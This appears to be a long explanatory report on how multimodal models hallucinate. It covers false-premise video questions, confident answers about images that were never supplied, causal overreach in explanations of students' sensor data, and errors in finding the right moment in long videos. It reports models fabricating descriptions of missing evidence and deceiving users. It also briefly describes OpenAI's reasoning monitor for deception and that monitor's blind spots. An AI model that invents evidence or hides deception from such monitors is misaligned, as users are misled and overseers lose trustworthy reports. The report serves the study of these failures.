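Suppose "red" scores 5 and the objection about sight scores 2, so the gap is 3. With *s* = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the largest possible increase is 4.1. If *G* is 0.9, the objection rises to about 5.7 and outscores "red". If *G* is 0.3, it rises only to about 3.2, so the model still answers "red".

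The eight open models' average accuracy on false premises rose from about 11% to 54.3%, while their average accuracy on true premises fell from about 65% to 51.6%. Only Qwen3-Omni improved on both. The researchers describe the method as a diagnostic step and say that it makes the other seven models more likely to object without improving their perception.

The probe did contribute information. Overturning a random fifth of the answers would have lost about as many correct ones, but it would have raised the share of false premises caught by at most 18 points, compared with 43 for the probe. However, the probe used the complete hidden states, including the clues from wording, so the gain doesn't show how much of the information came from the film.

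### Questions about images that nobody supplied

Researchers can also withhold the evidence, so that any description of it must be invented. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a test in which the company removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and asked the questions anyway. Its reasoning model o3 gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

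The improvement did not last in the next two models, which have much higher rates in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later with GPT-5.2. The table also includes OpenAI's estimates of how often the models deceived users in ordinary conversations. All figures are percentages, and the GPT-5 series figures are for the versions that reason before answering.

| Model | Answered about a missing image | Deceptive replies in ordinary conversations |
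|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.7 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3 (strict format), 34.1 (lenient format) | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8 (strict format), 54.0 (lenient format) | 1.6 |

OpenAI used a modified version of CharXiv for the two later models, so the first two rows are not strictly comparable with the last two. The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is clearer. OpenAI attributes it partly to prompts with strict output rules, such as an instruction to reply only with an integer, which GPT-5.2 followed instead of saying that the image was missing. But the rate also rose by 20 points with lenient rules, so the strict rules explain only part of the rise.

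In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) report an independent test at Stanford University that used new questions rather than repeating OpenAI's experiment. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, but gave the models no images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked for the language of a newspaper, it answered Spanish with one setting and Chinese with another.

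The result depended heavily on how the researchers asked. With a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described the missing images 90% to 100% of the time. In the companies' consumer apps, models noticed more often that the image was missing. But when the researchers added a line stating that the message had one attachment, models in the apps described missing images at a similarly high rate.

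Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge the replies, and counted every reply that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. That count may include a few replies that don't describe an image. Their results probably differ from the 9% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 because of the questions and settings as well as the scoring. A low rate on one test with missing images evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

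In one study, models given no images kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks, including Video-MME, so a model can answer correctly and still invent the evidence for its answer.

The same situation can arise even when the user has supplied a long recording. Suppose none of the 32 frames from the kitchen video shows Tom's visit, and someone asks which hand he used to take the tablet. The premise is true, but the model has no image of the event, much like a model asked about a chart that OpenAI removed.

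### Whether leading questions exaggerate the problem

All these tests deliberately include many questions that presuppose something false or missing. If people rarely ask such questions, the error rate in everyday use will be much lower. For example, if 2% of questions mention something that is not in the recording, and a model answers 85% of those as if it were, 1.7% of its answers will contain this error.

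Results on a stress test may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. In OpenAI's figures, the missing-image rate rose under both formats between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while the rate of deception in ordinary conversations fell from 7.7% to 1.6%.

But the rate for ordinary conversations measures deception rather than hallucination. OpenAI obtains it with a monitor that checks the model's written reasoning for signs of deception, such as lying about a tool's results or fabricating a citation. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, 81% of the conversations the monitor flagged in a validation test were deceptive, and it flagged 84% of the deceptive ones. If a model's reasoning includes music that isn't in the recording, its reply will match its reasoning, and the monitor may have nothing to flag. Most ordinary conversations also don't involve a recording.

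OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a way to measure rates closer to those in everyday use. Before release, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply in each, and labelled the new replies automatically. Researchers could do the same with real questions people ask about their recordings, if someone checked the answers against the recordings.

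People who ask about recordings may also ask leading questions more often than other users, because they have often forgotten what happened or were not there. Someone who vaguely remembers a visitor may ask what the visitor said, even if nobody came. A person who attaches a single photograph can see what is in it, so they are less likely to ask about something that isn't there.

Prompts sent by software can also be leading. An app that logs visitors might send a model an hour of video and require a number in reply, which is the strict format that GPT-5.2 did worst with. If the upload fails, the app may still record a number.

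Models also invent things without a leading question. More than half of the crash summaries that Sim and colleagues collected contained added details, although the prompt was neutral. The tests with false premises therefore exaggerate one source of error and miss others.

How often false premises occur also determines which model is more useful. On IMAVB, averaged over sight and sound, OmniVinci answered 73.4% of the questions with true premises correctly and 3.3% of those with false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.0% and 71.3%. If *q* is the share of questions with a false premise, the two models give equally many correct answers when

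73.4 (1 − *q*) + 3.3 *q* = 52.0 (1 − *q*) + 71.3 *q*, so *q* ≈ 0.24.

Below 24%, OmniVinci gives more correct answers, although it almost never notices a false premise. This calculation weights all errors equally. When someone is checking whether a relative took their medicine, a confident description of a dose that was never taken could do far more harm than a mistaken objection to the question.

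## Explaining a bad day from phone and watch data

Data from a phone and a watch often can't answer "Why did I have such a bad day yesterday?" in the way that a film can answer a question about the colour of a dress in it. The data may show that someone slept badly and walked less than usual, but not why. A model that blames stress may be right, but it is stating a cause that the data don't establish. This error is called epistemic overreach, and it can't be found by looking for data that contradict the answer. Reporting that the message on Lena's phone upset her is the same error.

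In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 14,922 such explanations, which three language models wrote about unusual days in the lives of American college students.

### Which days counted as unusual

The data come from three earlier studies in which students shared data from their devices and regularly reported their mood. StudentLife followed 48 Dartmouth College students for a ten-week term. GLOBEM covers 497 University of Washington students over four years, and CollegeExperience covers 215 Dartmouth students over several years.

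Zhu and colleagues looked for days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was low by that student's own standards. They calculated

*z* = (the day's value − the student's recent average) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how much the value usually varies. A day counted as anomalous if *z* was −1 or lower. One CollegeExperience student, for example, qualified with six hours of sleep, which gave a *z* of −1.01.

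This is a low bar, since about 16% of days would meet it if the values followed a bell curve. Many of the chosen days may therefore have reflected ordinary variation with no particular cause. The models still had to explain what may have contributed to each one, so the question was somewhat leading.

The researchers selected 829 days, 229 from StudentLife and 300 from each of the other studies. For each day, the models received text summaries of that day and the two before it, at three levels of detail. Each level includes everything in the level above it in the table.

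| Level of evidence | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Activity, sleep, mood | Activity, sleep, mood | Activity, sleep, mood |
| Interaction | Adds conversation, phone use, ambient light | Adds calls, screen use, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi | Adds conversation, calls, phone unlocks, app use |
| Context | Adds the student's calendar, classes and deadlines | Adds location and university term dates | Adds location and university term dates |

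### Two prompts and sixteen questions

Zhu and colleagues used two prompts. The open prompt asks what may have contributed to the anomalous day and includes mild reminders to separate observations from interpretations, flag weak evidence and avoid unwarranted certainty about causes. An ordinary user would probably include none of these reminders, so the open prompt may produce less overreach than a plain question would.

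The evidence-bounded prompt turns the reminders into rules. The model must use only the listed evidence, propose only causes it can trace to the data, and treat a missing value as missing, not as a sign that nothing happened. It must also hedge when the evidence is weak, with phrases such as "may suggest".

Three small models answered both prompts: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, the smallest in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Each model explained each of the 829 days at three levels of evidence with both prompts, which gives 829 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 14,922 explanations.

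A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged every explanation by answering 16 yes-or-no questions about it. They cover five kinds of overreach:

- Causes (three questions), such as naming a cause that the evidence does not support or treating two things that happened together as cause and effect.
- Missing context (three questions), such as ignoring a gap in the data.
- Confidence (three questions), such as presenting speculation as established.
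- Time (four questions), such as putting events in the wrong order.
- Diagnosis (three questions), such as inferring burnout or loneliness.

The score is the number of questions answered yes, divided by 16. Suppose the data show only that a student walked less than usual, and a model writes "She stayed in because she was stressed." The judge might flag an unsupported cause, an unsupported psychological state and overstated certainty, which gives a score of 3/16, or about 0.19. If the judge also flags the lack of hedging, the score rises to 4/16, or 0.25.

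One short sentence can therefore trigger several flags, while five unsupported causes can trigger the same flag only once. A score of 0.19 doesn't mean that 19% of the statements overreach.

### Causes that the data did not contain

The average scores with the open prompt were 0.168 for StudentLife, 0.139 for GLOBEM and 0.142 for CollegeExperience. These scores correspond to between two and three flags per explanation.

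Unsupported causes were the largest component in all three datasets. In StudentLife, the judge answered yes to 39.4% of the questions about causes, or about 1.2 of the average explanation's 2.7 flags. The rate was 29.5% in GLOBEM and 32.5% in CollegeExperience. Excessive confidence came next, at 23% to 26%, followed by unsupported diagnoses at 17% to 22%. Missing context accounted for little.

In a typical case, a StudentLife participant's mood score fell from 3 to 2 to 1 over three days. GPT-5-nano correctly described the drop but also suggested reasons for it, although it had only core evidence. The judge flagged seven items, for a score of 0.438.

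The models made almost no errors about time. Their task was much easier than that of video models, which often attach details to the wrong event. They received three daily records in order, and the prompt told them that the last one was the day to explain. Having so few of these errors also lowers the overall score, because a quarter of the questions are about them. Over the other 12 questions, StudentLife's average would be about 0.22 instead of 0.168.

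The score did not capture all of the overreach. One GLOBEM record listed 25.67 hours of sleep on a day that the software had marked as poor sleep. GPT-5-nano called the value anomalous, then suggested possible explanations for the sleep pattern. A day has only 24 hours, so the obvious explanation is a fault in the data. The judge gave this answer 0.375 for its unsupported causes and overconfidence, but none of the 16 questions covers whether the model should have doubted the reading.

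### What more evidence changed

If models speculate because they know too little about the day, more data should reduce overreach. The table shows the average scores with the open prompt.

| | Core | Interaction | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife, all models | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.168 |
| GLOBEM, all models | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| CollegeExperience, all models | 0.165 | 0.160 | 0.102 |
| StudentLife, GPT-5-nano | 0.211 | 0.208 | 0.223 |
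| GLOBEM, GPT-5-nano | 0.193 | 0.213 | 0.215 |
| CollegeExperience, GPT-5-nano | 0.194 | 0.207 | 0.200 |

Adding evidence did not change the average score in StudentLife and lowered it in GLOBEM and CollegeExperience, but GPT-5-nano scored slightly higher with the most evidence than with the least in all three datasets.

Most of the decline in the averages came from Llama. In GLOBEM, its score fell from 0.123 with core evidence to 0.023 with interaction data and 0.016 with context. In CollegeExperience, it stayed above 0.12 until the researchers added context, then also dropped to 0.016. A score of 0.016 means about one flag in every four explanations.

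Zhu and colleagues describe Llama as more conservative and closer to the record. They may be right, but a model with only three billion parameters might also have struggled with the longer input and repeated some of the numbers. An answer that lists the data and explains nothing would get almost no flags, so the score can't be used to tell restraint from failure to do the task. Qwen's scores fell less sharply, from 0.177 to 0.144 in GLOBEM and from 0.169 to 0.090 in CollegeExperience.

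Zhu and colleagues argue that the risk is highest when data are detailed enough to suggest an explanation but too weak to establish it. StudentLife includes each student's own deadlines, which make it easier to write that coursework caused one student's bad night than general term dates would.

A deadline the next morning may well have kept the student up. But finding out whether deadlines affect her sleep would require comparing many nights before deadlines with many other nights. If she has a deadline after three in ten of all her nights, and also after three in ten of her bad nights, her bad sleep isn't associated with deadlines. Three days of data are too few for this comparison, so the model has a possible cause but can't test it.

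The scores support this explanation only weakly. When the researchers added calendars, classes and deadlines to the StudentLife data, GPT-5-nano's score rose by 0.015, or about a quarter of a flag per explanation. Llama's rose by 0.006 and Qwen's fell by 0.016. The three datasets also differ in their sensors and students. Adding a false deadline to half the records would be a more direct test, because any difference in the explanations would come from the deadline.

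### A smart home where fuller data gave shorter explanations

An earlier study of smart homes suggests the opposite about evidence. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to explain what a resident was doing. Sensors recorded events such as someone opening a drawer, sitting on a chair or turning on the stove, and in one dataset a smartwatch recorded hand movements.

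The study compared two arrangements. In the first, GPT-4o received all the sensor events from a short window of time (16 seconds in the dataset with the smartwatch), chose the most likely activity and explained its choice. In the second, a separate classifier chose the activity. GPT-4o received only that choice and the events that had most influenced it, and then explained the choice. Both prompts included an instruction not to add inferences that the data did not directly support.

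The difference appeared when the classifier's verdict was wrong. In one case, it labelled watching television as "taking medicines" because the resident had moved their hands and been in the dining room. GPT-4o wrote that the movements suggested "a medicine bottle or a pill" and that the evidence "strongly supports" the verdict. When given all the events, GPT-4o wrongly chose "preparing a cold meal", but its explanation was a single sentence about moving from the kitchen to the dining room with active hands.

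In another case, the classifier mistook eating for clearing the table. GPT-4o defended that label by pointing out that the person was seated, which is a reason to doubt the label. When given all the events, GPT-4o correctly chose eating.

Fiori and colleagues report that explanations based on all the events were always more compact, and less convincing when the verdict was wrong. They illustrate this with three chosen examples and do not count unsupported claims. The two arrangements also differ in more than the amount of evidence, because a model given a verdict has to justify it, while a model that chooses the activity can pick the one that best fits the data. The longer arguments may have come from having to justify a verdict, in which case adding evidence would help only if the model could also reject the verdict.

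This would fit the student audit. Zhu and colleagues also told the models that the day was anomalous and asked for reasons, and this request stayed the same when the models were given more data. Fiori and colleagues suggest giving the explaining model both the classifier's verdict and all the events, which would help separate the two effects, but they did not test this.

They also found that more sensor events can give a model more from which to make up an explanation. In a home with mostly motion detectors, GPT-4o received data showing six minutes of movement near a desk, a piano, an armchair, a fridge and a stove, among other places. It concluded that the resident was probably preparing food, but the resident was working.

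In a survey, 247 participants gave the highest ratings to explanations written to defend the classifier's verdict, slightly lower ratings to those based on all the events, and the lowest to sentences from a fixed template. But they rated only explanations of correct verdicts, so the survey did not test whether they would notice a wrong one. The classifier was particularly unreliable about medicines. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections, was 0.43 for taking medicines, compared with an average of 0.86 across activities. A relative relying on an explanation that "strongly supports" a verdict about medicines would not learn from it that the classifier often gets them wrong.

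### Telling the model to stay within the evidence

GPT-4o mentioned a medicine bottle even when instructed to avoid unsupported inferences. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of such instructions by comparing their two prompts on data from the same days. Each table cell gives the average score with the open prompt, then with the evidence-bounded one.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
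|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |

The bounded prompt lowered the score by 37% to 42% on average across the models, depending on the dataset. Most of that improvement came from GPT-5-nano, whose scores fell by 59% to 63%, from more than three flags per explanation to about 1.3. Qwen's scores fell by 6% to 18%.

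Llama's average fell in every dataset, but its score rose in three of the nine combinations of dataset and evidence level. In GLOBEM with interaction data, for example, it rose from 0.023 to 0.038, a 64% increase but only about a quarter of a flag per explanation. All three increases occurred where Llama had scored close to zero with the open prompt. If it had been giving empty answers there, the stricter instructions might have led it to interpret the data a little more.

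The bounded prompt worked slightly less well for GPT-5-nano when the model had more evidence. Its bounded score rose between the core and context levels in all three datasets, from 0.070 to 0.088 in StudentLife, from 0.064 to 0.089 in GLOBEM and from 0.074 to 0.089 in CollegeExperience. The increases are small but again suggest that more data gave the model more to interpret.

The bounded prompt reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than it reduced excessive confidence. One of its rules forbids the model to state that one thing caused another unless the data include both, which may have let some causal claims through. A deadline and a short night can both be in the data without one having caused the other. A model that claimed a causal link between them would be following the rule, but the judge would flag the claim as overreach.

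### Why "may suggest stress" can still overreach

Hedging makes a claim sound less certain without adding any evidence for it. For example, Llama was asked about a StudentLife participant who had slept 13.86 hours and hardly moved. Given the bounded prompt, it wrote that it could not conclusively determine the reason, but offered interpretations anyway. The judge flagged five items, including an unsupported cause and an inferred condition, which gave the answer a score of 0.312.

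The sentences in the next table are invented, but they could all describe that day.

| Sentence | Hedged? | Supported by the data? |
|---|---|---|
| "Your phone data indicate almost 14 hours of sleep and very little activity." | No | Yes |
| "You were exhausted." | No | No |
| "The long sleep may suggest exhaustion." | Yes | No |
| "The data do not show why you were less active." | No | Yes |

Illness or a lazy Sunday would fit the readings as well as exhaustion does. A phone left on a desk all day might too, because StudentLife used the phone to track both sleep and activity. "May" is equally true of all these explanations, and mentioning only exhaustion makes it seem more likely than the others. A calibrated statement would need a probability for exhaustion, but three days of summaries provide no basis for one.

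Offering possibilities may still be reasonable, because the student knows things that the phone does not. The suggestion of illness might remind her that she had a fever, while a reply that only repeats the readings gives her little that a chart would not. But a suggestion can distort what she remembers, as misleading summaries did in the car-crash experiment. If she only vaguely remembers one bad day among many, she can easily fit that memory to a story about stress.

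Zhu and colleagues propose that apps separately list what the sensors observed, what is missing, what the data weakly suggest and what nobody can conclude from them. Users could then correct the account. For the student above, the app would leave exhaustion out of its explanation and could ask whether she had been carrying her phone. The researchers did not test this design with users, and their score doesn't measure usefulness. In one of their examples that scored zero, GPT-5-nano described a day of low activity and long sleep without naming a cause.

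### How far to trust the judge

Claude's instructions were to judge each explanation only from the data provided, without using common sense to fill gaps. This suits a test of evidence, but it may also penalise harmless inferences, such as that a person who slept for 14 hours had less time to walk. The records also stated which prompt had produced each explanation. If this made Claude more lenient towards explanations from the bounded prompt, that prompt's benefit would look larger than it is.

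Two of the researchers independently scored 100 explanations to check whether people could apply the 16 questions consistently. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach. Their scores differed by 0.091 on average, or about one and a half flags, but they tended to rank the explanations similarly (correlation 0.82).

The two people agreed on 86.3% of individual questions. Most answers are "no", which makes agreement by chance likely. If each person had answered "yes" to a random 15% of the questions, they would still have agreed on 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5% of them. The published figures also compare the two people with each other, not with Claude.

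Disagreements of this size affect an average over thousands of explanations less than they affect a single score. The fall of about 0.13 for GPT-5-nano is too large and consistent to be random scoring error, but a difference of 0.01 between two levels of evidence could easily disappear with another judge.

The models also received only a few totals and averages for each day, which software had computed from the raw signals. The audit therefore doesn't show whether a model given minute-by-minute readings would make fewer unsupported inferences, or whether it would flag an impossible sleep record.

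### Larger models and consumer products

All three models in the audit are small. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested four much more capable models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of Claude) on correlations that did not establish a cause. The six scenarios concerned companies' use of generative AI, not sensor data. The models withheld a causal judgment in 92% to 100% of trials when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice about the same figures.

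Okumura then asked the models to reconsider in terms of causal relationships, and 71% to 100% of the replies became cautious. So these models could recognise the problem but usually didn't mention it when someone wanted advice. The follow-up question nearly states the flaw, so this test is easier than noticing the flaw unprompted. Still, the result suggests that the wording of the request matters for large models too, and that an app could check an explanation with a second prompt before showing it.

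*Evidence-Grounded Mapping of Multimodal Human Sensing to Psychological Transdiagnostic Dimensions* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, on GLOBEM data. The models rated symptoms from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("a lot"), and GPT-5.4 judged whether the evidence supported each rating. If a model chose 1 and there was no relevant evidence, the researchers counted the rating as an abstention and excluded it.

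With sensor data alone, the judge found 80.6% of the remaining ratings reasonable. Adding the students' self-reports lowered this to 77.8% on average. The share fell for six of the seven models, including from 80.9% to 70.9% for GPT-5.5, so added evidence did not reliably help here either. But with self-reports alone, the share was only 7.6%. This is hard to explain, because questionnaires about anxiety and depression should be better evidence of symptoms than step counts are. The measure may depend heavily on what the judge treats as relevant. When the models first summarised the evidence in psychological terms, the share fell to 21.8% for sensor data and rose to 53.4% for self-reports.

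Consumer products have made similar mistakes. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), a columnist gave ChatGPT Health, then in early testing, ten years of his data and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F. His doctor disagreed and considered his risk of a heart attack very low, and the cardiologist Eric Topol called ChatGPT's assessment baseless.

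The grade rose to a D after the columnist added his medical records, but the extra evidence may not explain the rise, because the grade ranged from F to B when he repeated the question. Anthropic's Claude varied less, between C and B−. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the swings.

ChatGPT had relied heavily on the watch's estimate of how much oxygen his body can use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that such estimates are 13% too low on average. His resting heart rate readings also shifted sharply whenever he bought a new watch, which suggests that the devices measured heart rate differently. ChatGPT still treated the readings as a clear sign of his health.

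Some products apparently invent data as well. TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* reported in August 2026 that Google Health had given a Fitbit owner a workout summary that analyzed exercise form, which the owner said the device cannot measure. A user who knows the device can catch that error, but the columnist needed his doctor to tell him that the F was wrong.

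## Looking at the wrong moment of a long video

The models received the students' phone and watch data sorted by day, with the day to explain already chosen. A system that answers questions about a long video often has to find the relevant seconds itself, a step called localising. If the system picks the wrong seconds, the model may describe them accurately and still answer the question wrongly.

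In September 2026 Gong and colleagues published an experiment that measures how much such mistakes matter. They divided a video system's work into three stages: localising selects a stretch of video, watching extracts information from its frames, and reasoning turns that information into an answer. One cannot tell from a wrong answer alone which stage failed, so they replaced the output of one stage with something they controlled, kept the rest of the system unchanged and measured the change in accuracy. They did this for localising and watching, but not for reasoning.

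### Five stretches of the same video

The questions come from *CG-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark whose annotators watched videos of 10 to 80 minutes, wrote multiple-choice questions and marked the stretch that contains each answer. Gong and colleagues used 2,522 questions about 227 of the videos. The median video lasts 26 minutes and the median marked stretch lasts 10 seconds. CG-Bench puts 444 of the questions in a category labeled "hallucination". One question in this category lists five items and asks which a woman has with her after she gets off a plane.

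The researchers tested EVA, VideoMind and Video-R1, the same three systems as in their frame-count test. All three are small open systems with seven billion parameters each. Video-R1 has no localiser, so it makes no choice of moment to test. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Video supplied | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct span | 46.6 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| Span chosen by the system | 34.1 | 35.9 | – |
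| Whole video | 27.0 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| Random span of the same length | 29.0 | 31.4 | 30.6 |
| Span from the longest gap without evidence | 27.2 | 30.6 | 30.7 |

Accuracy was 17 to 18 points higher with the correct span of video than with a random one. The spans chosen by the systems' own localisers raised it by 5.0 points (EVA) and 4.5 points (VideoMind), about a quarter as much.

Random guessing would score about 14%, because the questions have seven options on average. The systems scored twice that even on spans that contained none of the marked evidence. CG-Bench excludes questions that GPT-4 could answer from the text alone, so the systems probably got some help from the rest of the video. A presenter's shirt, for example, is the same colour in most scenes. Without a test that supplied no video, it is hard to tell how much the wording of the options also helped.

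### Why the whole video hardly helps

The whole video includes the evidence, but VideoMind's usual 32 frames have only about a one in five chance of catching a ten-second event in 26 minutes, as with Tom's visit to the kitchen. Suppose VideoMind does as well as it does with the correct span when a frame catches the event, and as badly as it does with a random span when none does. Its expected accuracy is then

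0.205 × 49.3 + 0.795 × 31.4 ≈ 35.1%.

The measured figure is 34.8%. The close match is partly luck, since the videos and spans vary in length and one frame is less useful than several. Still, sparse sampling can explain the result even if the other 26 minutes did not confuse the model.

EVA did worse with the whole video than with a random span, probably because of how the test worked. EVA normally requests its own frames with a tool, and the researchers had to remove that tool. Without it, EVA refused to answer 20% of the questions. A follow-up prompt requiring an answer cut the refusals to 4%.

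If this explanation is right, localising should stop helping when evenly spaced frames already catch most events, as they do in a short video. On a set of shorter videos, the parts that EVA and VideoMind chose gave no better results than the whole video. The one-point gain from Google's agentic mode is also consistent with this, because the static mode already supplied a frame every second. Large models that can take in 26 minutes at that rate would have the same problem with a day or a week of recording.

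### How precise a localiser has to be

For 300 of the questions, Gong and colleagues widened the correct span around its centre. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Width of the span | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 45.7 | 50.3 | 46.7 |
| 4 times | 46.7 | 46.7 | 44.3 |
| 8 times | 43.3 | 46.0 | 45.0 |
| 16 times | 38.7 | 45.3 | 39.3 |

On the full set of questions, scores were two to three points lower with a span eight times too wide than with the exact span. With 300 questions, each score is uncertain by about five points, so the true drop could be zero or somewhat larger than this.

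The reason is again the spacing of the frames. Widening the ten-second span eightfold makes it 80 seconds long, so its 32 frames are 2.5 seconds apart and about four of them still show the event. At 16 times the width, about two do. A random ten-second span also has 32 frames, but almost always none of them shows the event.

The usual score for localisers is a poor guide to this. It divides the time that the chosen span shares with the correct one by the total time that the two cover together:

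overlap score = shared time / time covered by either span.

A span eight times too wide, with the evidence in the middle, scores 1/8, or 12.5%, and one 16 times too wide scores 6.25%. VideoMind's localiser averages about 7% on CG-Bench, close to the score for a span 16 times too wide, but VideoMind answered 35.9% of the questions correctly with its own spans and 45.3% with spans 16 times too wide. Its own spans include many complete misses and some good hits, whereas the wide spans always contain the evidence. Gong and colleagues propose scoring localisers on whether the chosen span contains the evidence, within some practical limit on its width.

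Giving a model more video than it needs may reduce accuracy more when the relevant detail is small. *FALCONEye* describes a test on videos averaging 79 minutes. Qwen2.5-VL answered 75.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly when given the right minute of video, and 84.1% when given a single frame that showed the answer. But the model can take in a single frame at higher resolution than the many frames of a clip, so the extra video may not be the only cause of the difference.

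### Missing frames and wrong frames

To test the watching stage, Gong and colleagues gave the systems the correct span, then either removed some of its frames or replaced them with frames from at least a minute away in the same video. The replacements kept the original time stamps, so the systems could not detect the swap from those. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Damage | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
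|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 49.5 | 46.5 |
| Half the frames missing | 41.0 | 45.3 | 47.2 |
| Half the frames wrong | 40.7 | 45.5 | 41.2 |
| Three quarters missing | 40.3 | 45.7 | 43.7 |
| Three quarters wrong | 39.3 | 43.0 | 41.0 |

Wrong frames probably do more harm than missing frames, because they also supply evidence for another answer, which may well be among the options. Suppose someone asks who took the tablet in the kitchen, and most frames of Tom's visit are missing. The few that remain still show Tom. But if the gaps are filled with frames of Lena at the counter, stamped with the time of Tom's visit, most of what the model receives points to Lena.

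The measured difference between wrong and missing frames is small, however. With three quarters of the frames damaged, wrong frames lowered scores by one to three points more than missing ones did. With half damaged, the extra loss was six points for Video-R1 and almost nothing for the other two systems. Gong and colleagues call wrong evidence "substantially more harmful", mainly because the loss from wrong frames was statistically detectable and the loss from missing ones was not. That does not show that the two losses differ, which would require comparing them directly.

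A random span can be treated as the extreme case, in which every frame is wrong. Accuracy then falls to about 30%, but it stays near 40% when three quarters of the frames are wrong. A few good frames therefore seem to help a great deal, and most of the drop in accuracy comes from losing the last of them.

This also qualifies the claim that localising matters about four times as much as watching. That figure compares a completely wrong span with a correct span in which half the frames are damaged, so the two stages were not disrupted equally. The watching test also changed only the frames the systems received and left their ability to read those frames unchanged. If a model mistakes Tom for Lena in a good frame, this experiment does not attribute the error to either stage.

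### Localising as a remedy

Always finding the right moment in the video would have reduced EVA's wrong answers from 66 per hundred to 53, and VideoMind's from 64 to 51. Removing about a fifth of the errors is a large gain for one change, but both models would still answer more than half of the questions wrong.

Some of the remaining errors come from very fine distinctions. One CG-Bench question asks for the colour of a hotel waiter's vest. The correct answer is claret, and the other options include burgundy, maroon, crimson and wine. Finding the right moment helps little with a question like this.

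A more thorough search can recover more of the possible gain. The *FALCONEye* system cuts a video into clips, describes each one in text and has a language model pick the promising ones. Qwen2.5-VL then answers the question from each of these clips, with a confidence score for each answer. The language model either accepts an answer or splits the best clips into smaller pieces and repeats the process.

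The full search answered 59.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 23.4% for the whole video and 26.1% for randomly chosen clips. Guessing would score 25%. Qwen2.5-VL reached 75.9% when given the right minute, so the search recovered about two thirds of the available gain. The search took nearly six minutes per question, about five times as long as processing the whole video once.

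The questions suit localising because their writers made sure that each answer lies in one short clip. A typical question asks which Chelsea player received a red card. Localising works less well when the evidence is scattered, as in EgoMemReason, whose questions draw on five separate stretches on average. The systems in Gong and colleagues' experiment accept only one continuous span, so for the 11% of questions with several marked stretches, the researchers had to supply everything from the first stretch to the last.

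Questions about absence are harder still, because a system has to cover the whole evening to establish that nobody took a tablet. A localiser searching for the tablet will return the best-matching stretch even if there was no tablet, and the model then receives a plausible scene of somebody reaching towards the windowsill.

What the model does after the search matters as much as the search itself. When the span came from a gap without evidence, all three systems gave a usable answer at least 98% of the time, and about 70% of their answers were wrong. The multiple-choice format encouraged this, since no option let them say the clip didn't settle the question. But a product that gives its model one retrieved clip and asks for an answer creates much the same situation.

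These results suggest that generous spans work better than tight ones, and that several candidate moments work better than a single guess, as long as enough frames fall on each. Gong and colleagues never compared giving a system the wrong span with giving it no video, so it is unknown which would have misled the systems more, or whether a failed search should return nothing.

Existing benchmarks do little to help choose a system that would benefit from better localising. Gong and colleagues compared nine configurations' scores on other tests with how much each improved when given the correct span of video, and found no detectable relationship. The gains ranged only from 11.5 to 17.8 points, each uncertain by about five, so there was little variation to predict. They also tested only one version of each system, so it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from the design or from the particular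 model.

### Correct answers that the video does not support

A system can also look at the wrong moment and still choose the right option. To find such cases, Gong and colleagues used an agent from *Dr.V* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) that checks another model's answer to a question against the video. The agent first checks claims about what is visible, such as objects, colours and numbers, then claims about actions and their order, and finally explanations and predictions. At each stage it can call separate tools that find an object in the frames and follow it over time. It then reports which claims the video does not support.

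Gong and colleagues ran this check on 900 answers from their three systems, using the longer videos in Dr.V's own benchmark. The figure for correct answers without sufficient support, 42% to 65% depending on the system, comes from this check. The systems' hallucination rates differed by more than 20 points, although their accuracy was much more similar.

The range is a rough estimate. The agent checks claims against a sample of frames, so it can miss frames that support a claim, just as a model misses Tom's visit. It also failed to produce a verdict for 3% to 17% of the answers.

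### Sirens in a crime drama

*Video-HolmesV2* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 784 films and series episodes that average 43 minutes. For each question, a model has to choose an option and cite the moments, in both picture and sound, that justify the choice.

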